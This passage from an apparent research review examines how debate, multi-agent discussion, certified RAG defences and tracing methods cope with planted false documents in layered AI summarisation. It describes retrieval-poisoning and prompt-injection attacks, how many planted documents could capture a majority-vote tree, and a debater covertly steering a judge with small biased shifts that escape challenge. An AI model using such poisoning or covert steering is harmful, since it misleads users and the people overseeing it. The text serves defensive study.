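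Debaters might have something to dispute if they were given different documents. If a program split the collection at random, only one debater would start with the planted document, and the other would have about half of the hundred documents that contradict it. Even if no document contradicted the planted claim, the second debater could report that its half contained no support for it. It would report the same about a true finding whose only source was in the other half, so the judge could not treat the lack of support as proof of a fake.

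A random split works less well against several planted documents, because three of them would all go to the same debater only a quarter of the time. Dividing the material by origin would be better, for example by giving one debater published articles and the other a trial register, because an attacker would then need to get false material into both.

There is some indirect evidence that separate knowledge helps. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work on simple oversight methods and found that the human judges had known things the models did not, which probably contributed to the good results.

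### Steering a judge with true statements

A debate can reach the right verdict and still leave the judge with a slanted view of another question. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe. The debater could support this true claim in several ways, and chooses evidence that also suggests poor maintenance caused the damage, although no one has asked about the cause. The opponent has little reason to object, since the bridge is unsafe.

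Holland and colleagues studied a mathematical version of this using doubly-efficient debate. At each step, the proponent reports a probability and shifts it slightly in a direction that depends on a hidden message. If the shift is small enough, the challenger can't win by disputing any single report, and the proponent wins almost as often as it would without the shifts. But the shifts all point the same way, so the transcript gradually reveals the message. The information revealed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a limit, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps.

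The numbers are less alarming than the bridge example. Even in the most favourable case the theorem covers, the shift must stay below 1/2,400 to be safe from challenge. At that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. This is a rough guide because the formula leaves out constants, but a debate with a dozen statements would reveal almost nothing in this way. The theorem measures how much information the transcript contains. It doesn't measure whether the transcript changes what the judge believes, or the effect of choosing which true evidence to present, which could be much larger in a short debate.

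As a partial remedy, the researchers let the challenger object to a persistent bias across a window of recent steps. An unbiased proponent with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a large enough persistent bias wins less than 1% of the time. But catching shifts too small for an ordinary challenge requires a window of more than 256 steps and more checking by the judge. A debater that steers the judge with two or three well-chosen quotations would leave no persistent bias to detect.

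## What happens when debaters work from false documents

The proofs about debate mostly assume reliable evidence, so only experiments can show what happens when a debater's document is false. Two teams have run such experiments, but their "debates" are more cooperative than the game Irving and colleagues proposed. Several copies of a model discuss a question and revise their answers, and none gains by exposing another's mistake.

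### One agent per document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, built a system called MADAM-RAG that gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another model call, the aggregator, then merges the answers into one and explains its reasoning. In the next round, each agent sees that explanation alongside its own document and can keep or change its answer. The process ends after three rounds, or sooner if no agent changes its answer.

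This setup resembles a small tree of summaries in which each first-layer node reads one document. A planted document can't affect how the model reads the other documents, but one agent reads only that document and presents its claim.

The researchers tested three models, all now old, on two datasets. FaithEval has 1,000 questions, each with conflicting documents and one right answer. RAMDocs, which the researchers built themselves, has 500 questions, some with several right answers because a name is ambiguous. For example, Michael Jordan is the name of both a basketball player and a computer scientist. To make false documents, the researchers took real web passages and replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a right answer, 1.1 are irrelevant and 0.6 are false. An output counts as correct only if it includes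 every right answer and no false one.

| Test and model | No documents | All documents in one prompt | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval, Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7% | 27.3% | 43.1% |
| FaithEval, Qwen2.5 72B | 26.4% | 38.5% | 57.7% |
| FaithEval, GPT-4o-mini | 31.0% | 21.0% | 38.5% |
| RAMDocs, Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| RAMDocs, Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| RAMDocs, GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

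MADAM-RAG beat plain retrieval by 16 to 19 percentage points on FaithEval but by only 2 to 6 on RAMDocs. The RAMDocs scores are harder to interpret because an output also fails if it leaves out one of several right answers, even if it repeats nothing from a false document.

On FaithEval, about two-thirds of Llama's improvement came before the agents had discussed anything, from reading the documents separately and merging the answers, which a tree can also do. Accuracy was 27.3% when the model read all the documents together, 37.8% after one round of separate agents and an aggregator, and 43.1% with up to three rounds.

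Discussion mattered more when Wang and colleagues removed the aggregator and joined the agents' answers together. Accuracy rose from 3.0% in the first round to 24.1% in the third, as agents dropped or corrected their answers. (The paper prints the first figure as 30.0%, but its other numbers fit only 3.0%.) With the aggregator in place, discussion after the first round removed few of the remaining wrong answers on RAMDocs. The share of given answers that were right was 67.4% after one round and 68.6% after three.

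### More false documents, or fewer true ones

In a further test with Llama, the researchers took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. With all three added, the false answer had three times as much support as either right one, which is a harder test than a single planted document. Accuracy fell by 46% when the model read everything in one prompt. MADAM-RAG's accuracy also fell, but it stayed higher at every number of false documents.

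Wang and colleagues also tested unbalanced evidence, using only true documents. One right answer always had one supporting document, while the other had one to three. As the imbalance grew, the single prompt's accuracy fell by up to 8%, apparently because the model increasingly left out the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG's accuracy fell less because the lone document still had its own agent. Using separate agents protects a true minority view, but it would protect a planted claim in the same way. Wang and colleagues did not test one false document against a growing number of true ones, which would be more relevant to a node with a fan-in of 10.

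Every RAMDocs question also comes with at least one document that supports a right answer, so its false claims are all contested. If a planted claim were uncontested, nine of the ten agents at such a node would report that their documents did not cover the subject, leaving the aggregator with only one answer. The worked example in the aggregator's instructions treats a document that doesn't answer the question as uninformative. An aggregator that follows this example would probably not treat the claim's absence from the other nine documents as a reason to doubt it.

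### When one debater has read something false

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, gave the same false passage to none, one, two or all of three agents and let all three discuss the question. The agents without the passage had no documents and relied on what the model already knew. They saw only what the exposed agents wrote, not the passage itself, which resembles the position of a higher node in a tree.

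The study's most useful feature is its comparison group, in which three copies of the model answered independently and a program took the majority answer. The same number of copies were exposed to the passage as in the debate. Without this comparison, a debate might look robust only because two unexposed agents outvote one exposed agent.

The researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b on factual questions, moral judgements about short scenarios, and sentences with a missing word. The table averages results across the three models. For an agent working alone, the last column gives its accuracy when it received the passage.

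| Task and method | None exposed | One exposed | Two exposed | All exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, debate then vote | 51.0% | 45.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |
| Factual questions, vote without debate | 50.3% | 46.0% | 25.5% | 19.7% |
| Factual questions, one agent alone | 49.5% | | | 19.4% |
| Moral judgements, debate then vote | 88.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% | 43.5% |
| Moral judgements, vote without debate | 88.3% | 85.9% | 37.4% | 27.5% |
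| Moral judgements, one agent alone | 87.4% | | | 29.2% |
| Missing words, debate then vote | 85.2% | 74.5% | 59.7% | 48.5% |
| Missing words, vote without debate | 83.8% | 80.0% | 53.4% | 45.8% |
| Missing words, one agent alone | 82.5% | | | 43.8% |

When one agent was exposed to false documents, debate was never significantly better than voting alone. On moral judgements, it was significantly worse for all three models. One exposed agent lowered scores on those judgements by 2.4 points when the agents answered independently and by 11.7 points when they debated first. When two or all three agents were exposed, debate usually did better than voting alone, though not for Llama on missing words.

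This pattern makes sense if discussion pulls the agents towards one another. In debates about moral judgements with one exposed agent, the share of unexposed agents holding the wrong answer rose from 16% in the first turn to 26–31% in the third. Among exposed agents, the share fell from 53–64% to 31–47%, depending on the model. Discussion therefore helped correct the exposed agent but misled some of the others, which does more harm than good when most agents start out right.

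One planted document at a node is the minority case, so having agents answer separately and vote may be safer there than having them discuss. Voting helps only if the other agents have some independent reason to disagree. Once a planted claim reaches the root's inputs, debaters who all read those summaries are more like the group in the last column. Debate helped that group, perhaps because agents had more chances to notice a conflict with what they knew, but their accuracy stayed far below that of one unexposed agent.

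The passages in these debates were unusually effective. Two models had confirmed that each passage supported the wrong answer, and passages that failed this check did only a seventh to a third as much harm to single agents on the moral and missing-word tasks. Rewriting the false claim as a rumour, a hoax or propaganda made little difference, changing the odds of an error by at most about a third. Relevance mattered much more than style, and irrelevant passages, whether true or false, usually lowered a single agent's score by at most 6 points.

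The exposed agent did more damage because it disagreed with the others more often. It did not seem especially persuasive. Unexposed agents that disagreed with it in the first turn switched to its answer less often than they switched to the answer of a dissenting unexposed peer. Other agents adopted the exposed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24–62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (0–17%). Late documents had a similar advantage in Zhu and colleagues' tests of research agents.

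True information also spread, sometimes better than false information. On missing words, giving one agent a true passage produced 48–81% of the gain from giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage caused 25–28% of the corresponding loss. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and GLM showed none. This is mildly encouraging for giving debaters different parts of a collection, since a debater who finds a document contradicting the planted one could influence the whole group.

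### Votes, warnings and verifiers

The figures in the table come from debates that end in a vote. Becker and colleagues also tested what they call consensus, in which the last speaker's answer becomes the group's. When one agent was exposed, voting did better than consensus by 7 to 13 points on moral judgements. Much of the difference came from debates that the exposed agent decided by speaking last. When all three agents were exposed, consensus did about as well as voting or better, by up to 9 points. A designer who expects planted documents to be rare should therefore probably choose a vote.

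A one-sentence warning that any extra information might be wrong, and that the agents should check it against their own knowledge and the task, helped them cope with false passages. When all three agents were exposed to a false passage, the warning raised voting accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points. When one agent was exposed, it raised accuracy in four combinations, by 6 to 10 points. It did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true or absent.

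The effect of such a warning depends on what the model learned in training. The models had a fair chance of answering these questions without a passage, but no model could use its training to tell whether an invented trial or the fake Apollo-9 fitness tracker was real. This may be why a similar warning had little effect when Dong and colleagues tested search agents on recent facts.

Adding a verifier never raised accuracy. This extra agent read the finished discussion and listed claims that the question itself did not support, noting whether each seemed plausible. Its report changed 2–25% of final answers, and on moral judgements it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM. The verifier could not look anything up, and its report arrived after the agents had stated their solutions. Checks applied after a debate may work better if the verifier can open the sources.

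Debate among three agents also used far more tokens, at 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with 900 to 4,800 for three independent answers. When no agent was exposed to a false document, the extra tokens brought almost no benefit.

Another way to stop debaters from sharing a mistake is to give them different search tools. In *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026), one debater searches an index of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web, and both write new queries after reading each other's arguments. But the system stops early if the debaters agree and their answers score well enough for relevance and faithfulness, which it defines as

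faithfulness = statements that the retrieved documents support / all statements in the answer.

An answer copied from a planted page gets a faithfulness score of 1, and a quotation from that page would pass a word-for-word check. If both debaters found and accepted the planted claim, the debate could end before the judge saw anything.

### Debates over genuine passages

The best-known evidence that debate helps a judge comes from experiments with genuine documents. In studies led by Julian Michael in 2023 and Akbir Khan in 2024, debaters could read a long passage that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Khan's team found that debate also helped weaker AI judges, and that making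 the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

The judge in these experiments is in much the same position as the root of a synthesis tree, which sees no source documents. But the passage determined the right answer, so a debater could settle the question by quoting the relevant part, and nobody had to ask whether the passage was true.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge assess it.

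### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate can correct someone who starts with a false belief. This matters for layered oversight because a judge may already have accepted a planted claim from a summary. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

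After reading a debate, people chose the true statement 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% before. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate was statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two statements.

When the researchers weighted several people's votes by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. In a larger sample that included the people who went on to such discussions, 61.3% of all judgements made right after the debate were correct, compared with 75.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6% of judgements were that confident, so an overseer who trusted only those would need another way to decide most cases.

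The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast between people and AI judges than its results do:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Gemma is a very small model, and the two other small models also lost accuracy. The larger models usually answered correctly before the debate, so it had little to correct. Even Claude Sonnet 4, which did worst among the larger models, ended with far higher accuracy than the human judges.

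The researchers created mistaken AI judges by instructing models to hold the false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These judges may just have been following their instructions, which were to answer from the assigned point of view but revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that had read a false claim in a summary might be easier to correct.

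Panels of AI judges had a problem similar to the one Becker and colleagues found among debaters. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A tree that uses several copies of one model to check a summary could therefore lose a correct objection if the copies discuss it before deciding.

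### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about AI judges, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model, which could see the whole problem and the solution, judged whether it was correct. The critic could choose its side, whereas the debaters in Carro and colleagues' study had to defend assigned statements.

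Debate did better than consultancy in three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In these three pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often with debate than with consultancy, and rejected right ones about as often. In one of these three, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the logic puzzles by itself and the judge only 12.5%. Debate had no significant effect in the other two pairings.

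According to the researchers, debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treats the critic's objection as something to check. Neither condition held in the two unsuccessful pairings, where the judges also checked solutions much less often once a critic was involved. The study can't show whether one condition matters more than the other, because it had only five pairings and the two conditions were always present or absent together.

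Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Similarly, most of MADAM-RAG's improvement on FaithEval came from the first round. A critic that objects once and names the evidence may be nearly as useful as a long exchange, and it requires much less computation.

These findings also suggest that debate could work against a planted document only if the critic has an advantage over the judge, such as having found a document that contradicts the claim, and the judge opens that document. In programming, a judge can check an objection by working through an example, but a critic who says only that a claim has a single source gives the judge much less to check.

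### A panel above the debates

The closest example here of debate in layers is in *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026), which describes a system that looks for limitations a scientific paper's authors did not mention. Five AI sceptics work separately on scope, methods, theory, reproducibility and fairness. Each makes a claim supported by a quotation from the paper, another agent defends the authors, and the sceptic revises or withdraws the claim. A moderator then decides whether the claim is valid and whether to open a more specific debate one level below it, which is the only extra level.

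A panel then reviews the claims that survive these debates. The panel is a single model call that considers each claim from all five points of view. It reviewed 908 claims and changed 398 of them, or 43.8%. It merged 171 claims that fell into several categories, lowered the severity of 155 and moved 70 to a different category. It rejected only two, or 0.2% of the claims it reviewed.

A planted claim that got through the lower debates might therefore reach a layer that edits claims but almost never rejects them. The experiment can't establish whether this risk is real. The lower debates may have already removed most of the bad claims, which is how the researchers explain the low rejection rate. Nobody inserted claims known to be false, so the two rejections don't show how many the panel should have made. The panel also seems to have been useful. With it, 40.3% of the system's claims matched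 limitations raised by reviewers or later papers, compared with 34.6% without it. Claims that matched nothing could still have been valid.

Only 61.6% of the quotations in the panel's final output appeared word for word in the paper, compared with 78.2% for a single sceptic working without debate. The researchers attribute the difference to sceptics combining evidence from several places. A program that rejected every inexact quotation would remove nearly two-fifths of the panel's quotations, probably including many reasonable paraphrases.

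Each debate also covered a single real paper, with no outside search. A sceptic could notice that the paper's conclusions went beyond its results, but would have little chance of discovering that consistent results were invented. Of the known limitations that every tested system missed, 42% required knowledge of later work to spot. A planted study in a large collection poses a similar problem, because the evidence against it is in other documents.

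### False documents and false arguments

Some of these experiments measure whether a group can recover when one member sincerely relies on a false document. Others measure whether a judge can recognize a bad argument or a wrong solution when reliable evidence or knowledge is available.

| Study | What was false | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Some of the documents | Other documents and the model's own knowledge |
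| Becker and colleagues | A passage given to some or all agents | The agents' own knowledge |
| Hidden-passage debates of 2023 and 2024 | One side's answer | A genuine passage |
| Carro and colleagues | One side's assigned statement | The opponent's arguments and the judge's knowledge |
| Elasky and colleagues | Some of the proposed solutions | The problem itself |
| *Tree-of-Concerns* | Nothing that the researchers planted | The text of the paper |

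Good results in the last four rows are weak evidence of protection against planted documents. When a debater misrepresents a genuine passage, the opponent can expose the error by quoting the passage correctly. This doesn't work if the debater has accurately reported a planted document, so the opponent has to find evidence elsewhere.

None of these studies planted a single false document among the sources for a multi-level debate. Wang and colleagues come closest in their use of documents, but their agents' answers pass through only one aggregator, and every question has a competing true document. *Tree-of-Concerns* has multiple levels of debate but no planted evidence. Neither of the two studies with false documents gave agents a reason to search for evidence against each other's claims, which debate is supposed to provide.

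## Limiting and tracing the influence of one document

Certified defences set a limit on how much damage one false document can do, which none of the debate experiments did. They combine answers by a rule simple enough that researchers can prove what a given number of planted documents could change, whatever those documents contain. But the guarantees are much weaker when the same rules run in layers.

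### Answering from each passage alone

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built the first such defence for RAG, called RobustRAG. Its main version works in four steps:

1. A program gives each of the ten retrieved passages to the model separately.
2. The model answers the question from that passage alone, or replies that it doesn't know.
3. The program extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
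4. The model writes the final answer from the keywords with high enough counts, without seeing any passage.

A planted passage can spoil only one of the ten answers. Repeating a word in that answer doesn't help the attacker, because each answer adds at most one to a keyword's count.

For multiple-choice questions, the last two steps become a simple vote. Suppose the attacker can add k′ passages, which push out the same number of genuine ones. The result is safe if, among the genuine passages that remain,

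votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′.

If one of ten passages is planted, nine are genuine. A 6-to-3 vote among those nine is safe, but a 5-to-4 vote is not, because the attacker could use the planted passage to force a tie.

Free-text answers are harder to certify. Keywords with counts well above the threshold always get through and those well below it never do, so the attacker can affect only the keywords near it. The certification program has the model write an answer for every combination of these borderline keywords and records the worst answer. If there are too many combinations, it gives the question a score of zero.

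The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with one planted passage among ten. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events.

| Task | Ordinary RAG, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 79% | 78% | 69% |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Natural Questions | 57% | 56% | 31% |
| Biographies, score out of 100 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |

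Certified accuracy is the share of questions the system would answer correctly whatever the planted passage said, even if the attacker knew everything about the defence. Accuracy under real attacks is usually much higher. With another small model, Mistral 7B, certified accuracy on RealtimeQA's short answers was 38%, but the system answered 72% of questions correctly under the PoisonedRAG attack. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 80% to 15%. Certified accuracy drops to zero once the attacker controls five of the ten passages.

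The certificate describes a system's performance on a test set. Computing it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be genuine, so a user can't use it to check whether the answer to a new question is safe.

RobustRAG reduced accuracy only slightly on short questions in the original tests. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger drop after retesting it with three models. Without an attack, it scored 6 to 10 points below ordinary RAG on Natural Questions and 14 to 20 points below on biographies. This suggests it would also do poorly on summaries, because a list of keywords leaves out most of what a longer text needs. RobustRAG also took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG in the original tests.

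The threshold for keywords has another consequence for planted documents. For short answers, a keyword needs a count of at least

min(0.2n, 3),

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. If five or fewer of the ten passages address the question, the threshold is 1 or less, and a single planted passage can get its keyword through. The certificate takes this into account, so such questions usually fail it. But the defence itself offers little protection when few other passages cover the subject.

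### Keeping the documents that agree

To lose less information, Shen and colleagues use the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. A small model compares every pair of answers and marks any that contradict each other. A program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The main model reads those documents in full.

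With GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, this method's accuracy without an attack was 66.0%, almost the same as ordinary RAG's 66.6%. When the researchers put a prompt injection in the top-ranked of ten documents, accuracy was 59.6% with the method and 31.2% without it. They report similar trends for false assertions.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents and that the contradiction detector is very accurate. With m genuine documents, the chance that the detector wrongly finds a contradiction between two of them must be below 1/(2m). That limit is about 6% if eight of ten documents are genuine, and 1.25% if 40 of 50 are. The paper's detector gets about 9% of cases wrong on an ordinary test set and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests also count other kinds of mistake, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the condition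 is hard to meet. The guarantee also holds only when there are enough documents, and the theorem doesn't specify how many.

Searching for the largest consistent set takes too long with 50 documents, so the researchers instead drew 20 samples of two documents each and compared the 20 resulting answers. The sampling favours highly ranked documents, with each document 10% less likely to be drawn than the one ranked just above it. The document in 50th place appears in at least one of the 20 samples for only about 2% of questions, so it is unsurprising that an attack there left GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions unchanged at 68.6%. The sampling would leave out an honest document in 50th place just as often.

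A tree of summaries has no search ranking to break ties between equally large consistent sets. Choosing the largest consistent set would also keep any uncontested claim. A fake review of the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker contradicts nothing else in the collection, so it would belong to every such set. A genuine finding that appears only once would also be kept if nothing contradicts it, which is an advantage over voting.

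Two certified methods from 2026 use geometry instead of comparing answers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has a separate open model read the question with each document, measures how the document changes the model's internal activations, and discards the outliers. The researchers prove that only genuine documents remain if planted ones are in the minority and if every planted document affects the activations differently enough from every genuine one. The second condition assumes much of what a user would want to establish, and the researchers acknowledge that not every false document meets it.

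When given an even number of documents, the method also passes on at most half of them, whether or not there is an attack. If every node in the four-layer tree did this, at most 625 of the 10,000 documents could contribute to the answer.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms many small subsets of the retrieved documents, turns each subset into an embedding, and picks the embedding at the centre of the smallest region that contains more than half of them. In one test where a fifth of the retrieved texts were planted, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

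Their theorem limits how far planted texts can move the resulting embedding, but not how far the answer can change, because a small shift in an embedding could still alter a name or a number. The method also needs more than half of the subsets to be free of planted documents. With two planted documents among ten, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are, which is less than half.

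### Stacking majority votes

Nobody seems to have published a certificate for a tree of summaries, but a simplified tree shows what could go wrong. Suppose that all 10,000 documents answer the same yes-or-no question and that every node passes up the answer held by a strict majority of its ten inputs. An attacker needs six inputs to control a node. Controlling the root therefore takes six of its inputs, six inputs to each of those, and so on down to

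6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 6⁴ = 1,296 documents.

In a single vote among all the documents, the attacker would need 5,001. The tree needs far fewer for the same reason that a party can win most electoral districts with a minority of the votes. The attacker wins some nodes narrowly and gives up the others completely, so many honest votes have no effect. More layers make this worse:

| Collection and design | Planted documents needed | Share of the collection |
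|---|---|---|
| 10,000 documents, one vote | 5,001 | 50% |
| 10,000 documents, two layers, fan-in 100 | 51² = 2,601 | 26% |
| 10,000 documents, four layers, fan-in 10 | 6⁴ = 1,296 | 13% |
| 100,000 documents, five layers, fan-in 10 | 6⁵ = 7,776 | 8% |

An attacker needs fewer documents to prevent an answer than to choose one. If five of a node's ten inputs fail to support the true answer, that answer has no strict majority, so 5⁴ = 625 documents could leave the root undecided.

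These figures assume that the attacker can choose where each document goes. If a program shuffles the collection after the attacker submits their documents, the attack is very unlikely to work. With 1,296 planted documents placed at random, on average fewer than one of the 1,000 first-layer nodes would contain six or more of them. The attacker needs 216 such nodes in the right places.

Grouping by topic gives an attacker some of that control back, because the attacker can write documents that a clustering program will put together. The designer has to choose between shuffling, which protects the vote, and grouping by topic, which lets models compare contradictory documents in their original wording.

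A single document can't turn the root's answer from true to false in this tree. At most, it can turn a narrow majority into a tie or a tie into a false majority, and only if the vote is that close at all four nodes above it. Strict majority voting is therefore a strong defence against one planted document when many documents answer the question.

Most documents in a real collection don't mention any given claim, so the result depends on how the system counts those documents. If they count as abstentions, a planted document wins at its first node whenever none of the other nine documents there covers the subject. In the earlier example, where 100 randomly placed documents contradict the claim, this happens about 91% of the time. The claim would usually lose later, because at the third node about six of the other nine inputs would carry the true answer. But a claim that no other document contradicts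 would reach the root with the support of only one document.

If silence counts as a vote against a claim, the uncontested claim fails at the first node, but so does every true finding that only one document reports. Even with the best possible placement, any claim, planted or true, would need 1,296 documents to reach the root. Almost no specific claim in a large collection has that much support. Majority voting can therefore help answer a question that many documents address, but it is a poor way to decide what to include in an open-ended summary.

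### When branches share a page

RobustRAG's proof relies on each passage belonging to only one group. A tree that assigns every document to one branch meets this condition. The condition may fail when the lower branches are research agents that search the web separately, because the same editable page often appears in the results for differently worded questions. If six of ten branches read that page and accept its claim, one edit to the page produces a majority.

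The guarantee then depends on how many branches a planted page reaches. A designer could assign each page to one branch, or count all the branches that rely on the same page as a single vote. Neither rule would account for a copy of the text on another site.

Splitting a question also weakens a guarantee. Xiang and colleagues suggest handling complex questions by dividing them into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each. Suppose that an answer depends on three sub-questions, each with the 38% certified accuracy that Mistral 7B reached on short answers. If the results are independent, the system can certify all three only

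0.38³ ≈ 5%

of the time. Even at the 71% that the same model reached on multiple-choice questions, the figure would be 36%.

### Removing a document and running the tree again

Even if a system that summarizes documents in a tree can't guarantee a limit on one document's influence, it can measure that influence afterwards. The most direct test is to remove the document and check whether the claim disappears from the answer. If the system has stored every summary, it needs to rerun only the four nodes above that document instead of all 1,111 in the tree.

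Testing every document this way would take 40,000 calls, 36 times as many as building the tree. Each test requires rereading nine other documents at the first layer, so testing them all would mean reading the whole collection about nine times. At roughly $600 to $1,100 per reading, the first-layer reading alone would cost about $5,400 to $9,900.

Working down from the root is much cheaper if the claim came through a single branch. The system first leaves out each of the root's ten inputs in turn, which takes 10 calls. Once it finds the input that carries the claim, it does the same one layer down, where each test requires two calls. The total is

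10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100 calls.

A debate can trace a disputed claim along the same path with less computation than a removal test, but it shows only where the claim appears. The removal test also shows whether the answer depends on the claim.

Random variation makes the results harder to interpret, because a model may write a different summary from the same inputs. Suppose a claim appears in 80% of repeated runs on the same documents. Testing each of 10,000 documents once would make about 2,000 harmless ones look responsible. Testing each document five times and requiring the claim to disappear every time would reduce that to about three, since 0.2⁵ is 0.00032, but the full test would take 200,000 calls.

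Duplicates cause the opposite error. If two documents make the same claim, removing just one may not change the output, so both look harmless. Testing every pair isn't practical, because 10,000 documents form almost 50 million pairs. It would be better to find all the documents that make the claim and remove them together.

A removal test can't show whether a document is false. If a genuine trial is the only source for a finding, removing it has the same effect as removing a fabricated one.

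### From a wrong answer back to the poisoned text

Tracing methods for RAG start from one answer that a user has reported as wrong, so they don't have to test the whole collection. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first such method, RAGForensics. It retrieves the top five texts for the user's question and uses a model to judge whether each one encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It removes the texts that do and retrieves again, stopping once it has found five that don't.

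The researchers tested it on three attacks and three question sets, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. It worked almost as well when attackers tried to disguise their texts by adding the correct answer. After removing the flagged texts, the system can run the original question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, the model probably produced it without help from a poisoned text.

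RAGForensics did much worse in the tests in *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by many of the same researchers. The paper added four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 54–87% of the poisoned texts from these attacks on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, apparently because instructions in the texts misled the model that judged them.

Their successor, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgment. It works down the ranked list of texts in batches of five and checks whether each batch produces the same wrong answer. It stops when half of the batches no longer produce that answer. Checking past the first batch matters because deleting only the top five texts could let other poisoned texts replace them.

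RAGOrigin then scores each text on three measures: how similar it is to the question, how well it helps a small model predict the question's words, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. It clusters the texts into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

Across nine attacks on those two question sets, RAGOrigin found nearly all of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. Removing the texts it flagged cut the attacks' success rates to 0–1%. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight specialised processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent in model fees. However, the attacker had planted five texts for each question, and a single one might be harder to identify.

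Both methods find texts that support an answer, so they depend on users being right when they report that answer as wrong. RAGOrigin's threat model assumes that users report wrong answers honestly. A malicious user could instead report a correct answer and perhaps cause the system to delete the documents that support it. An operator should check the evidence before removing anything. Dividing texts into two groups will also put some of them in the suspect group even if there was no attack.

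Neither method would transfer directly to a tree. Both rely on the planted text resembling the user's question, but a question about the main findings of 10,000 documents resembles none of them. Searching for the suspicious claim would probably work better. In a graph index, the operator would also have to rebuild the descriptions and summaries that still contain the claim.

### Keeping links through the layers

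Tracing would be easier if every sentence in a summary kept a link to its source. *Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic linking on summaries by GPT-3.5, a model from 2023. Ordinary summaries were harder to trace than those the model wrote by paraphrasing sentences a program had already extracted. In the paraphrased extracts, analysts judged that the suggested passages fully supported 59% of sentences about natural disasters and at least 74% for both news and cyber-security.

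The comparison favoured the extracts, because for the news summaries the linking program had only about five sentences to choose from. Current models would presumably do better, but even small losses compound over several layers. If 74% of sentences kept a usable link at each merge, only about 30% would still have one after four merges.

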